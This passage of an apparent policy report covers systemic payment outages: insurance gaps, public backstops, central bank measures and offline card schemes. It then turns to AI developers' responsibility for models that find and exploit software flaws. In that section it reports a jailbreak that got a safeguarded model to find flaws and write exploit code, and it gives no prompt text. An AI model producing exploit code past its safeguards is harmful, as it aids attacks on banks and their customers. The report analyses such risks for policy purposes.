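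A single bank has little reason to pay for this resilience itself, because an outage at a shared supplier would take down its rivals too. Clearing houses and payment operators can spread the cost over every bank that uses them, so it makes sense to start there. Wraight reports that Form3 already runs its payment service on several clouds at once, with its customers sharing the cost. But those customers all depend on Form3, whose own software could fail on every cloud at the same time.

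Two cloud providers may also share more than their customers realise, because they build on much of the same open source code. A flaw in that code could stop both at once, which would put the risk of losing both closer to 1% than to 0.01%. A bank or operator paying for a second supplier should therefore ask both suppliers for a list of the main components they run on, and pay extra only where the lists differ.

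## Who pays, and who keeps payments running, when the whole system fails?

If one flaw stops both suppliers anyway, someone has to bear the losses and someone has to restart payments. In the ten-bank example, shops and households bear £4.5 billion of the £5 billion loss, and most of them could not claim their losses from anyone. Insurance is the usual way to spread a large loss, but it works badly when everyone's loss happens on the same day.

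### Why insurers avoid shared failures

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance a year of an outage that costs it £10 million. The insurer would pay £100 million a year on average. If the outages are unrelated, £200 million would cover the claims in more than 99.8% of years.

If one fault would stop all 1,000 firms at once, the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £10 billion in the other. The average is still £100 million a year, but the insurer must always have £10 billion available. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, it costs the insurer £500 million a year. Each firm would then have to pay about £600,000 a year to insure against an average annual loss of £100,000, compared with about £110,000 if outages were unrelated.

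Hurricanes also hit many customers at once, but insurers can pass part of that risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. A reinsurer can offset a hurricane in Florida with a quiet year in Japan, whereas a flaw in a widely used program can hit customers in both places on the same day. *Systemic Cyber Risk: A Primer* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) reports that many people in the industry call a cyber risk "systemic" when they consider it uninsurable because the losses are large, strike many clients together and are hard to model.

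Insurance also misses people who are harmed indirectly. In 2021 a ransomware attack shut the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American East Coast. Forscey and colleagues point out that insurers lost little, because most of the losses fell on people further down the supply chain, who probably had no cover. Shops and households would be in the same position in a payment outage. Even a shop with cyber insurance might get nothing, because cover for lost business usually starts only after a waiting period, often eight hours or more.

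### What Lloyd's excludes

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace where many insurers sell cover, including much of the world's cyber insurance. In August 2022 it told them to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023. The exclusion must cover at least attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function or its security. Under the insurers' model clauses, disruption to essential services can trigger the exclusion, and those services include financial institutions and financial market infrastructure.

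A bank might therefore have a valid claim if a hostile government broke into only that bank's systems, but not if the same government stopped payments across the country. The attacker in the ESRB's most severe scenario fits the exclusion almost exactly.

Insurers had reason to want clearer war exclusions. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, and insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck because the old exclusion described traditional warfare, and an appeals court agreed in 2023.

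The new exclusions do not apply to attacks by criminals or to faulty updates. But many cyber policies separately exclude failures of infrastructure that the customer does not control, such as electricity, telecoms and the internet. Depending on the wording, this may also exclude payment systems, so a bank's cover for the loss of Bacs or Visa depends on its own policy.

### Public backstops

A backstop is a public promise to cover losses beyond what firms or insurers can bear. American proposals for a cyber backstop start from terrorism insurance. Insurers began to exclude terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the government to share the largest losses.

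An insurer first pays claims up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of insurance. Above that, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20%, as long as losses across the industry exceed $200 million. If an insurer collected $1 billion in premiums and then faced $700 million in claims, it would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in total. The government would pay the other $400 million, some or all of which it can recover later through a surcharge on insurance policies.

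*Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), finds that the federal terrorism insurance programme has helped to stabilise the market and that insurers would probably limit their cover or leave some markets without it.

Treasury guidance already makes cyber liability insurance eligible for the federal terrorism backstop, according to Insurance Business' *The hidden coverage gaps behind America’s terrorism backstop*. But the government pays only after the Treasury certifies an act of terrorism, meaning an attempt to coerce the public or influence the government. Theft for money does not meet that test, and neither does a supplier's faulty update. In May, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the Treasury that the framework did not suit cyber risk (FDD, 2026). It asked the department to recommend a separate federal reinsurance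 programme focused on risks that insurers already cover.

An earlier proposal, *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop* (2024) from Business Executives for National Security (BENS), recommends a pool for losses that war exclusions leave out, with business interruption as the main concern. Insurers would still choose their customers and set their prices. A programme limited to existing cover would help a payment system after a huge criminal attack, while the BENS pool would help after an attack by a hostile state. Both would pay through insurance policies, so a shop without one would get nothing.

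The United States has discussed a federal cyber insurance program for years without adopting one. The Government Accountability Office recommended in 2022 that the government assess whether cyber risk needed its own insurance scheme, and in July 2023 the Biden administration asked the Treasury's insurance office to explore one, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *U.S. to study possible federal cyber insurance program*. Congress now has a chance to decide, because the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) expires at the end of 2027. H.R. 7128, a bill to renew it for seven years, has bipartisan support but largely keeps the existing structure, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*. One of its few changes would require the Treasury to announce within 30 days that it had begun deciding whether an event was terrorism.

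### A rescue without a bargain

Britain has already rescued a company after a cyberattack without any such scheme. At the end of August 2025 an attack made the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down its systems, and its factories stopped for about five weeks. Suppliers to those factories had no orders and were running out of cash. On 28 September the government announced that it would guarantee a £1.5 billion commercial loan to JLR, repayable over five years, so that the company could support its suppliers. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyberattacks by their economic damage, later estimated the total cost at £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations.

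Press reports said JLR had no cyber insurance when it was attacked. The retailer Marks & Spencer, which was attacked that April, was insured and received £100 million from its insurers, but no loan guarantee. A board comparing the two cases could conclude that having many dependent suppliers is a substitute for insurance.

That conclusion would go too far. A guarantee is worth much less than its face value, because the company still owes the money. If the guarantee cut the interest rate on JLR's £1.5 billion loan by two percentage points, JLR would save £30 million a year. JLR itself lost hundreds of millions of pounds, so no sensible board would have welcomed the attack for the sake of the loan. The guarantee also protected thousands of workers at suppliers who had no say in JLR's security.

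The weakness was the timing, because a government that negotiates after an attack, with factories idle, can demand little in return. Before the attack, the government could have offered the same guarantee to any large manufacturer that kept tested back-ups, carried some insurance and held enough cash to pay its suppliers for a month.

### Would conditions make firms prepare?

Suppose a firm has a 1% chance a year of losing £500 million in a shared outage. A back-up would cost £2 million a year and cut the loss to £200 million. The government is considering a backstop that pays 80% of whatever loss remains. The firm's expected cost per year, including the back-up, depends on who qualifies:

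| Who gets public help | With the back-up | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £4.0m | £5.0m |
| Every firm | £2.4m | £1.0m |
| Only firms with the back-up | £2.4m | £5.0m |

Without government help, the firm buys the back-up and is £1 million a year better off. If the government helps every firm, the firm would lose money by buying the back-up, because the government would get most of the benefit. If only prepared firms qualify for help, the firm is £2.6 million a year better off with the back-up than without it. Help on this condition therefore gives the firm a stronger reason to prepare than no help.

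The condition works only if firms believe it. A firm will still buy the back-up if it puts the chance of being rescued without it, on the same terms, below 65%. Each rescue like JLR's may raise directors' estimate of that chance, and an outage that stopped many firms together would raise it further, for the reasons given in theories of collective moral hazard.

The government could keep the condition believable by promising emergency loans directly to suppliers, shops and households, while leaving the owners of an unprepared firm to face their own losses. This would have worked only partly for JLR, because its parts makers would still have needed a customer. It suits payments better, because a shop that loses a week's sales to a card outage will have customers again as soon as the cards work.

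Private insurers can also check conditions that a government would struggle to, because they already ask customers about their back-ups and charge more for poor answers. This supports a backstop like TRIA, in which insurers pay first and then cover a fifth of the remaining losses. But TRIA charges insurers nothing in advance. A cyber version could charge them more for covering firms that all depend on the same supplier, which would give them a reason to ask customers which suppliers they use.

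### What a central bank can do on the day

Compensation arrives weeks later, but people cannot wait that long to receive wages or buy groceries. The central bank can act within hours, mostly by helping banks pay each other.

A central bank can keep its settlement system open late. On 20 October 2014 the Bank of England's RTGS system was down for about nine hours. The Bank extended CHAPS until 8pm, nearly four hours later than usual, and settled that day's payments before closing. This works when the system recovers the same day. It also gives banks time to catch up after a fault elsewhere, as the Federal Reserve's late closing did after an attack on a supplier.

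A central bank can also lend. Suppose a healthy bank has £0.5 billion in its account, owes £2 billion today and is waiting for £3 billion from a bank whose systems are down. The healthy bank can borrow £1.5 billion overnight against assets such as government bonds. At 4% a year, the interest for one night is about £164,000. It can get the loan quickly only if it has already pledged the assets.

If the settlement system is down, staff can settle payments by hand. T2's emergency channel handled only a few dozen in February 2025, so manual settlement has to be reserved for payments whose failure would cause chaos, such as those owed to clearing houses.

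Banks generally pay for settlement systems through fees, so they share the cost of back-up sites and late shifts. The public carries the remaining risk that a borrower defaults and its assets don't cover the loan. None of these measures helps a shopper whose card does not work.

### What central banks think is missing

On 1 December the think tank OMFIF and the security technology company Giesecke+Devrient published a survey of 25 central banks. More than 70% said a day-long outage at their country's biggest payment provider would be a critical or significant danger to financial stability, Tronco reports. In 57% of the markets, the three largest providers handle three quarters of transactions, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Digitales Zentralbankgeld* (2026).

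Only 8% of the central banks said people would be able to pay offline widely in such an outage. The rest split evenly between saying offline payment would be unavailable and saying it would be limited or private, as Jones (2026) reported for Reuters in *Une étude révèle que les banques centrales s'inquiètent des attaques*. Answers differed little between rich and emerging economies. Seventy-one percent of the central banks named offline payment among the problems that most needed public intervention.

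The survey records opinions from a small group, and one of its publishers, Giesecke+Devrient, has a commercial interest in the answer because it supplies technology for the central bank digital currencies that the report recommends as one remedy. The 92% figure is more credible, because a central bank should know whether its own country's shops can take payments offline. None of the 25 considered technology the main obstacle to a digital currency, and they pointed instead to policy, regulation and governance.

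### Cash

People can still use cash when card payments fail, because it needs no connection at the till. Kriis.ee's *Payments and cash*, Estonia's official crisis advice, recommends keeping a week's cash at home in case of a long disruption. That puts the cost on households, and many will not follow the advice.

Most people would have to get cash after the outage began, if the machines still worked. Under Latvia's plan for this, its four largest banks must keep at least 100 priority cash machines running for at least 14 hours a day, with a stable power supply, and stock them so that a customer can take out at least €500 a day, according to Latvijas Banka's *Access to critical financial services*. If each withdrawal takes a minute, 100 machines can serve 84,000 people in a 14-hour day. Latvia has about 1.5 million adults, so it would take more than two weeks for each of them to make one withdrawal.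 The OMFIF survey report warns more generally that cash networks that have shrunk with falling use may not cope with a rush.

Banks pay for cash machines and would like fewer of them. When Lithuania proposed a law requiring more machines and branches, the banks objected. They had installed 100 extra machines under a 2022 agreement, and more than a third of those remain largely unused, according to LRT's *Lithuania explores offline card payments during emergencies* (2026). Low use in normal times is a poor measure of a fallback's value, but it explains why no bank would volunteer to keep one.

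### Offline cards

The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) describes Sweden's scheme for offline card payments, which relies on the chip in the card. The shop's terminal must first try to reach the bank. If it can't, the customer inserts the card and enters a PIN, and the chip approves the purchase by itself. The chip keeps a running total and refuses further purchases once the total reaches a limit, which for new cards should cover at least a week of household essentials. The limit resets the next time the card reaches the bank. The terminal stores the purchases for up to seven days and sends them on when the connection returns.

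The rules also determine who bears the loss if a customer turns out to have no money. The card networks let shops selling food, medicine and fuel accept at least SEK 2,000 (about €200) per purchase at the card issuer's risk. Without that rule, shopkeepers would have good reason to refuse such payments.

The Baltic states and Sweden have taken different routes to much the same thing:

| | Latvia | Estonia | Lithuania | Sweden |
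|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of play | In use | Rehearsed in June 2026 | Still planning in April 2026 | In use since July 2026 |
| Basis | Security law and central bank regulation | Central bank decree | Draft law of 2025 | Agreement led by the central bank |
| Who provides it | Four banks | Five banks | Firms with a mobilisation contract, under the draft | Seven card issuers |
| Offline limit | €200 per card | Set by each bank | A set amount for a week's essentials | At least SEK 2,000 per purchase |

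Estonia's rules are the strictest. Eesti Pank's *Descriptions and requirements for continuous operation of payment services and cash circulation* (2018), a decree that the central bank last amended in February, allows an interruption of at most 12 hours. In an emergency, banks must still handle 70% of their usual number of transactions and keep at least a tenth of cash points open. They need two power supplies and two data providers on separate routes, and generators or batteries that last 24 hours. A bank that keeps its data abroad must have another way to run the service when the usual link is down, which would matter to a bank that relies on a foreign cloud.

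The decree also explicitly requires that customers still be able to pay by card if the usual card infrastructure is lost. British and EU rules don't require this, so a bank there can record its dependence on a payment system without offering customers another way to pay. Latvia has a similar requirement for bank transfers, which must continue between banks and the Treasury even if STEP2, a Europe-wide clearing system, is unavailable.

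Estonia tested its scheme on 10 June by cutting communications for an hour at six shops. BB.LV's *Paying with cards without internet* (2026) reported that only a few people could not pay, mostly young customers who had a phone but no physical card. The trial was small, and the shops still had electricity. In Latvia the scheme has already kept shops trading during real communication faults, according to Latvijas Banka's *Offline card purchases have been introduced by 10 retailers*, but it does not work in a shop without power. It also does not help people who do not know they should carry a card. Latvijas Banka reported that 29% of Latvians polled in February had heard of the scheme, up from 23% six months earlier.

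Banks, card processors and shops pay most of the cost of offline card payments, which is modest because the chips already existed. An executive at SEB, one of Estonia's largest banks, said in ERR News' *Card payments soon possible without internet access* that not much would change for banks. Yet the industry had not built a national scheme by itself. It seems each firm would invest if it trusted the others to, because a card with an offline chip is useless at a terminal that refuses it. Sweden's central bank solved this by bringing the participants together from autumn 2024, though they promised only to "strive". It helped that six of the banks were already subject to its rules on preparing for crises.

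Small countries have an advantage here because a group of four banks can coordinate easily. Worry about war nearby also gave Baltic governments a reason to insist that banks prepare. The United States has thousands of banks and no authority with a comparable duty to keep shop payments running.

### A second route, or a new kind of money

Offline card payments use the same cards and terminals as ordinary ones, so an attacker who damaged the terminals' software could stop both. A separate payment route would avoid that, and Sweden is studying an offline version of Swish, a phone payment service owned by its banks. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a priority, partly to strengthen national control over payments. Lithuania wants a national payment system by 2030 as an alternative to Visa and Mastercard. Banks and merchants would normally pay for such a system through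 fees, as they do for cards. People would use it every day, so it would get more testing than an emergency system that sits idle for years. But if it shared a telecoms network or cloud service with the card system, a failure there would stop both.

When a customer pays with an offline card, the shop receives a claim that the banks settle later. With an offline digital currency issued by a central bank, the value itself would be stored on a phone or card and pass from one device to another, much like a banknote. According to OMFIF's *Is offline functionality worth the effort* (2024), the European Commission hopes an offline digital euro would offer more privacy, keep payments running when connections are poor, and provide access for people without bank accounts.

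The cost of a digital euro would be mostly public. In October 2025 the ECB estimated that it would spend about €1.3 billion before the first issue, which it hoped for in 2029, and about €320 million a year after that. Banks would pay to adapt their own systems. Only part of this spending should be counted as the cost of a fallback, because the digital euro would also be a currency for everyday use. Still, a country that mainly wants people to be able to buy food during an outage can achieve most of that with offline cards, much sooner and for much less money.

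### Restoring the records

If an attack destroys a bank's account records, neither cash machines nor offline cards can show customers their balances. American banks created Sheltered Harbor for this case after industry exercises in 2015. Each night, a member bank copies its essential account data in a standard format, encrypts it and stores it in a vault cut off from its other systems. If the bank cannot recover, another firm can load the data onto a separate platform and give customers access to their balances.

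Members fund the arrangement through fees that rise with their size, which makes it a club good. Each bank has a private reason to join, because a good copy of its data may save it even when no other bank is in trouble. The arrangement is less certain to work in a shared failure, because a platform that can take over for one bank may not have capacity for ten, and the firms that would run it could be victims too. Like any nightly back-up, the vault may also hold data that an intruder has already altered, so a bank needs several generations of copies.

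### Objections

The main worry about offline payment is fraud, since a terminal that cannot reach the bank cannot check the account balance. Spending limits keep the losses manageable. If a million people each spent €150 offline and 1% of them never repaid it, the banks would lose €1.5 million. A thief would need both the card and its PIN. A customer with cards from several banks could overspend on each, but the banks would know whom to pursue.

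Lithuania's draft law would deliberately accept more of this risk. During mobilisation, people could make payments even without enough money in their accounts, according to Vixio's *Lithuania Steps Up Payments Infrastructure Preparedness For War* (2025). The government should probably cover the resulting losses, because it would be using the banks to deliver emergency relief.

Double spending is a harder problem for an offline digital currency. Someone who broke into a device's secure chip could copy the money on it and spend the copies in several shops before any of them reconnected. The loss would fall on the central bank or on whoever held the copies, depending on the rules. Tronco reports that Federal Reserve staff looked for fully offline digital payment systems in 2024 and found no evidence of any in real use. Many services sold as offline still need a connection later to settle. Strict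 limits on how much a device can hold and how long it can stay offline would contain the damage, but would make the currency less useful in a long outage.

A public fallback might also discourage private ones. This matters little in a shared outage, because no bank in the ten-bank example would build a fallback alone. It matters more when only one bank's systems fail. If customers can use offline cards whenever their bank is down, the bank suffers less from the outage and has less reason to keep its own systems running. To preserve that incentive, a regulator could count every hour of offline use caused by a bank's own fault as a service interruption, with the same reports and penalties as before.

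## What responsibility falls on the companies that build dual-use AI?

Offline cards and emergency loans limit the harm after a shared system has failed. The companies that build frontier AI models can act earlier, because they decide whether a model that finds and exploits software flaws is available to everyone, only to approved users, or to no one. How much responsibility this gives them depends on how much harm restricting access would prevent.

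### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have prevented the accident most cheaply. If a carmaker could use a £5 part to prevent a type of crash that drivers could avoid only by not driving at night, the carmaker should pay for those crashes, even when a driver's mistake led to them.

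An AI developer can be in much the same position as the carmaker. Suppose a new model would raise the chance of the ten banks' shared outage from 1% to 2% a year if anyone could use it. The outage costs society £5 billion, so the model would add £50 million a year to the expected loss. The developer could remove the added risk with safeguards costing £20 million a year, while the banks' fallbacks cost £40 million. The same safeguards would also protect hospitals, power companies and banks in other countries. On these figures, the developer can prevent the added harm more cheaply than the banks, though the banks may still want fallbacks for outages unrelated to AI.

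The calculation changes if a rival sells an equally capable model without safeguards. Attackers use the rival's model, the chance of an outage rises to 2% anyway, and the £20 million cost of the safeguards brings no benefit. If the rival model arrives six months later, the safeguards prevent half a year of extra risk, worth £25 million, at a cost of £10 million. Restraint is still worthwhile, but its main benefit is giving other people time to make repairs.

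A developer can stop its model from writing an attack on a database program, but it cannot install the repaired version at a bank or decide how long customers can wait for their wages. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test in 1972, placing responsibility on whoever is best able to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. A developer is the first to learn what its model can do, while a bank knows which of its systems are old and what would happen if they stopped. Under this test, the developer is responsible for decisions about the model and the bank for decisions about its systems.

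### Who got in first

In April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to search their own code, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. The Paypers reported that 40 organisations received access, including 12 launch partners such as Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the first group at about 50 and reports that by June its members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That total does not show how many flaws were repaired, and Anthropic described checking and repairing them as the bottleneck.

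The first group included only one bank, according to a Reuters report by Becker. Several other American banks soon joined. On 16 April, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe promised British financial institutions access to Mythos within a week (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). But according to Euronext, an adviser to the British government later said that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access, mainly the local operations of American lenders.

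Euro area banks waited longer for access to Mythos. In late April, sources told Reuters that they would get it soon, according to the Cyprus Mail (2026). The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, wanted the EU to demand access, because banks had to try the model to learn which of their weaknesses it would find. In May, Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board on the threat to banks, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). The Cyprus Mail reported that euro area banks still had no access on 7 July, when the ECB told them to write plans against AI-enabled attacks.

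Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, told banks in May that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction", according to Insurance Journal (2026). He had a point, since a bank can replace old servers and rehearse its recovery without a special model. It can also install repairs for flaws that others found with Mythos, as some EU banks were doing by May. But no American partner was going to search a German bank's own payment software. Any flaws there would stay hidden until the bank or an attacker got a comparable model.

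On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many make software that other organisations rely on. This is a sensible way to choose, because a repair by one supplier can protect thousands of customers without access to the model. The ESRB found that the wider schemes reached some EU institutions, but not in every member state.

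### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, while Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government used export controls (the rules on selling sensitive technology abroad) to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

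In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic traces the cause to a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found, meaning a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that when it gave weaker models the same task, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

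Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this finding. But if it is right, the order prevented very little, because an attacker could have switched to one of the other models, and an American export order does not bind a Chinese developer. The order also cut off the defenders who were using the models to find and repair flaws.

The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune reported. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised to give the government early access to its strongest new models. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to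 DW.

The ESRB's July note described Glasswing as "effectively halted". The controls had ended a week before the note came out, but Mythos 5 had returned only to some American organisations, so the description was still roughly accurate for a bank in Frankfurt. The ESRB warned that governments could use access to such models as leverage.

The next such order could be worse for Europe. Greenberg Traurig's client summary *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider checking AI users' nationality. If developers build those checks, a future order could cut off foreign banks and leave American ones connected. In June, American customers lost access too, which probably gave Washington a reason to settle quickly.

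### What is on offer now

By December the choice was no longer simply between having the model and not having it:

| Offer | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anyone | The full model, with safeguards that block or limit risky work |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | The same underlying model, able to do tasks that Fable's safeguards stop |
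| Claude Security | Business customers | A search of their own code and suggested repairs |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved companies and security workers | OpenAI models for defending their own systems |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations with a separate approval | Specialised models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber for advanced authorised work |

Daybreak is OpenAI's counterpart to Glasswing. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* recommends that most companies start with the Blue tier. Approved security companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare can also build OpenAI's cyber abilities into their own products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

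In September Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a wider scheme in which security teams apply through a verification programme. The price is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that a full attack takes about 100 million tokens, so a bank could run a test of that size on itself for $800 to $4,000, compared with $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview. Even a small bank can afford that, but passing the vetting and finding staff to act on the results are likely to be harder.

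Users must normally let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can check for misuse. A bank's data may include a list of weaknesses in its defences. Anthropic is developing a way to run these checks on data stored in the customer's own systems.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 in September after five months of negotiation and was also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). ENISA can use the tests to warn banks about what the models do, but banks still have to search their own code.

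### Protection for members first

Early access is a club good because the developer can exclude outsiders. Repairs to shared software still reach everyone, but repairs to a member's own code help only that member.

Publishing a repair can also hurt outsiders for a while, because attackers can work backwards from it to find the flaw. A member that found the flaw can test the repair before publication, but outsiders learn of it on the same day as attackers.

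If payments depend on the weakest link, protecting most banks may do little to protect the system. Suppose an attacker picks one of ten connected banks and can stop payments by breaking into it. The attempt works 5% of the time against a bank without the AI model and 1% of the time against a bank that has used it to repair its systems. If nine banks have done so, the attacker picks the tenth, and the chance of a stoppage is still 5%. The nine are safer from direct attack, but the system is no safer until the tenth has used the model too. Real attackers do not always know which bank is weakest, so partial access does some good, but less than the number of banks with access suggests.

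A developer still has a good reason not to admit everyone. If each member had a 0.1% chance a year of letting a criminal use its access, through theft or a dishonest employee, the yearly chance that at least one would do so would be about 5% with 50 members, 18% with 200 and 63% with 1,000. The real figure is unknown, but at any fixed chance per member, the overall risk grows with membership. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, far more than any vetting scheme could safely admit.

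Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a way to ease this conflict. Customers of Claude Security submit their own code, and Mythos searches it and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Customers never give the model instructions, so a thief who stole a customer's password could not simply ask for an attack on somebody else, though the thief could still learn about that customer's flaws. Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open source software, which protects users whether or not they are customers.

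Banks could reduce the risk by sharing one membership. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry schemes to cover frontier models, so that institutions can respond as a community. If fifty small banks set up a joint team to search their code for weaknesses, the developer would vet one organisation instead of fifty, and each bank would pay a fiftieth of the fixed cost. But the team would be an attractive target, because it would hold details of the weaknesses at all fifty banks.

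Aldasoro and colleagues want defenders to get frontier models before attackers do, and suggest encouraging operators of systemic infrastructure to help test new models before release. Companies like Visa would then be among the first to get access. A private AI developer that chooses its own partners has no duty to give such operators priority, and it may prefer large customers.

### Why restraint is hard to keep up

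Developers face a collective action problem much like the banks'. Suppose two developers have equally strong models, and each can sell its model to everyone or only to approved defenders. Restricting it costs a developer £200 million a year in lost sales, and another £300 million a year of its business moves to the rival if the rival does not restrict. If both restrict, the public avoids £1 billion a year of harm. If only one does, attackers use the other model and the harm is the same as before. For the first developer, compared with a world where both sell to everyone, the results are:

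| | Rival restricts | Rival sells to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts | −£200m | −£500m |
| Sells to everyone | +£300m | £0 |

Each developer is £500 million better off selling to everyone, whatever its rival does, so both do. Restraint by both would cost them £400 million in total but save the public £1 billion. A promise between them to hold back would not help, because each would gain by breaking it. Only a penalty of more than £500 million a year would make restraint each developer's best choice.

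Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless both restricted their strongest cyber tools. Government pressure and fear of blame may explain some of this. Restraint has also become cheaper, because a developer whose safeguards block only dangerous requests can still sell the rest of the model to everyone. If this cut all the costs in the example to a tenth, a penalty or loss of reputation worth £50 million would be enough to make restraint worthwhile financially.

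Such partial restraint depends on the safeguards working. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to the public. It released Fable 5 a week later, less than three months after judging Mythos too risky for general use (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic says that it doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before release and that government testers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Competition may also have influenced the timing, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

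Open-weight models limit what developers' precautions can achieve. If the gap estimated in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) holds, by about May or June 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as capable as Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that other companies would build models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

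A half-year head start helps defenders only if they use it well. In that time a software maker can repair a known flaw, but a bank can't replace a thirty-year-old payment system. The head start therefore best protects people who run modern, well-maintained software, who probably needed it least.

### What competitors may agree

Developers could agree to hold back together, but in the United States an agreement between competitors to limit what they sell is normally illegal because it usually hurts customers. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had formed such an agreement by publicly supporting slower development.

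Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work need not wait for one. Each position makes sense for a different kind of cooperation. Telling a competitor about a new jailbreak limits nobody's sales, so it carries little legal risk. A promise not to release a model before June, backed by a fine, limits sales directly, and this kind of agreement would change the sums in the table.

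In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be enough to reassure companies that want to exchange warnings, but it would probably not protect a joint delay.

Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which is on the safer side of this line. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first test if Anthropic's account is correct. A shared scale might have helped the government judge the report before it issued the June order. The scale would not stop a developer from selling a dangerous model,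 since each company would decide how to respond.

Anthropic also wants governments to turn such standards into binding rules for all frontier developers. These rules would avoid the antitrust problem and stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones. They would also suit large companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more customers.

### Would liability help?

A developer that expected to pay for misuse would have its own reason for restraint, even without an agreement. In the two-developer example, a company that sold its model to everyone would gain £500 million, but if it had to pay for the harm, it would owe £1 billion.

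Developers would rarely have to make that payment under existing law. A court may decide that the criminal who carried out the attack is responsible and the developer is not. Shops face another obstacle because they would be claiming for lost sales, not damaged property. In *Spartan Steel*, an English case from the early 1970s, contractors cut the power cable to a steel factory. The Court of Appeal made them pay for the metal spoiled in the furnace and the profit on it, but not for the profit lost while the factory stood idle. American courts generally take a similar approach. Under this approach, a shop that could not take cards for two days would probably be unable to recover its lost sales.

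Lawmakers could change this by letting victims of misuse claim damages from developers, but they would have to choose between negligence and strict liability. American judges often decide whether somebody was negligent by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the first example, a developer that skipped £20 million of safeguards against £50 million of expected harm would be negligent. But if attackers already had an equally good open-weight model, the safeguards would have prevented nothing, and the developer would owe nothing. A negligence rule would therefore put the most pressure on the leading developer.

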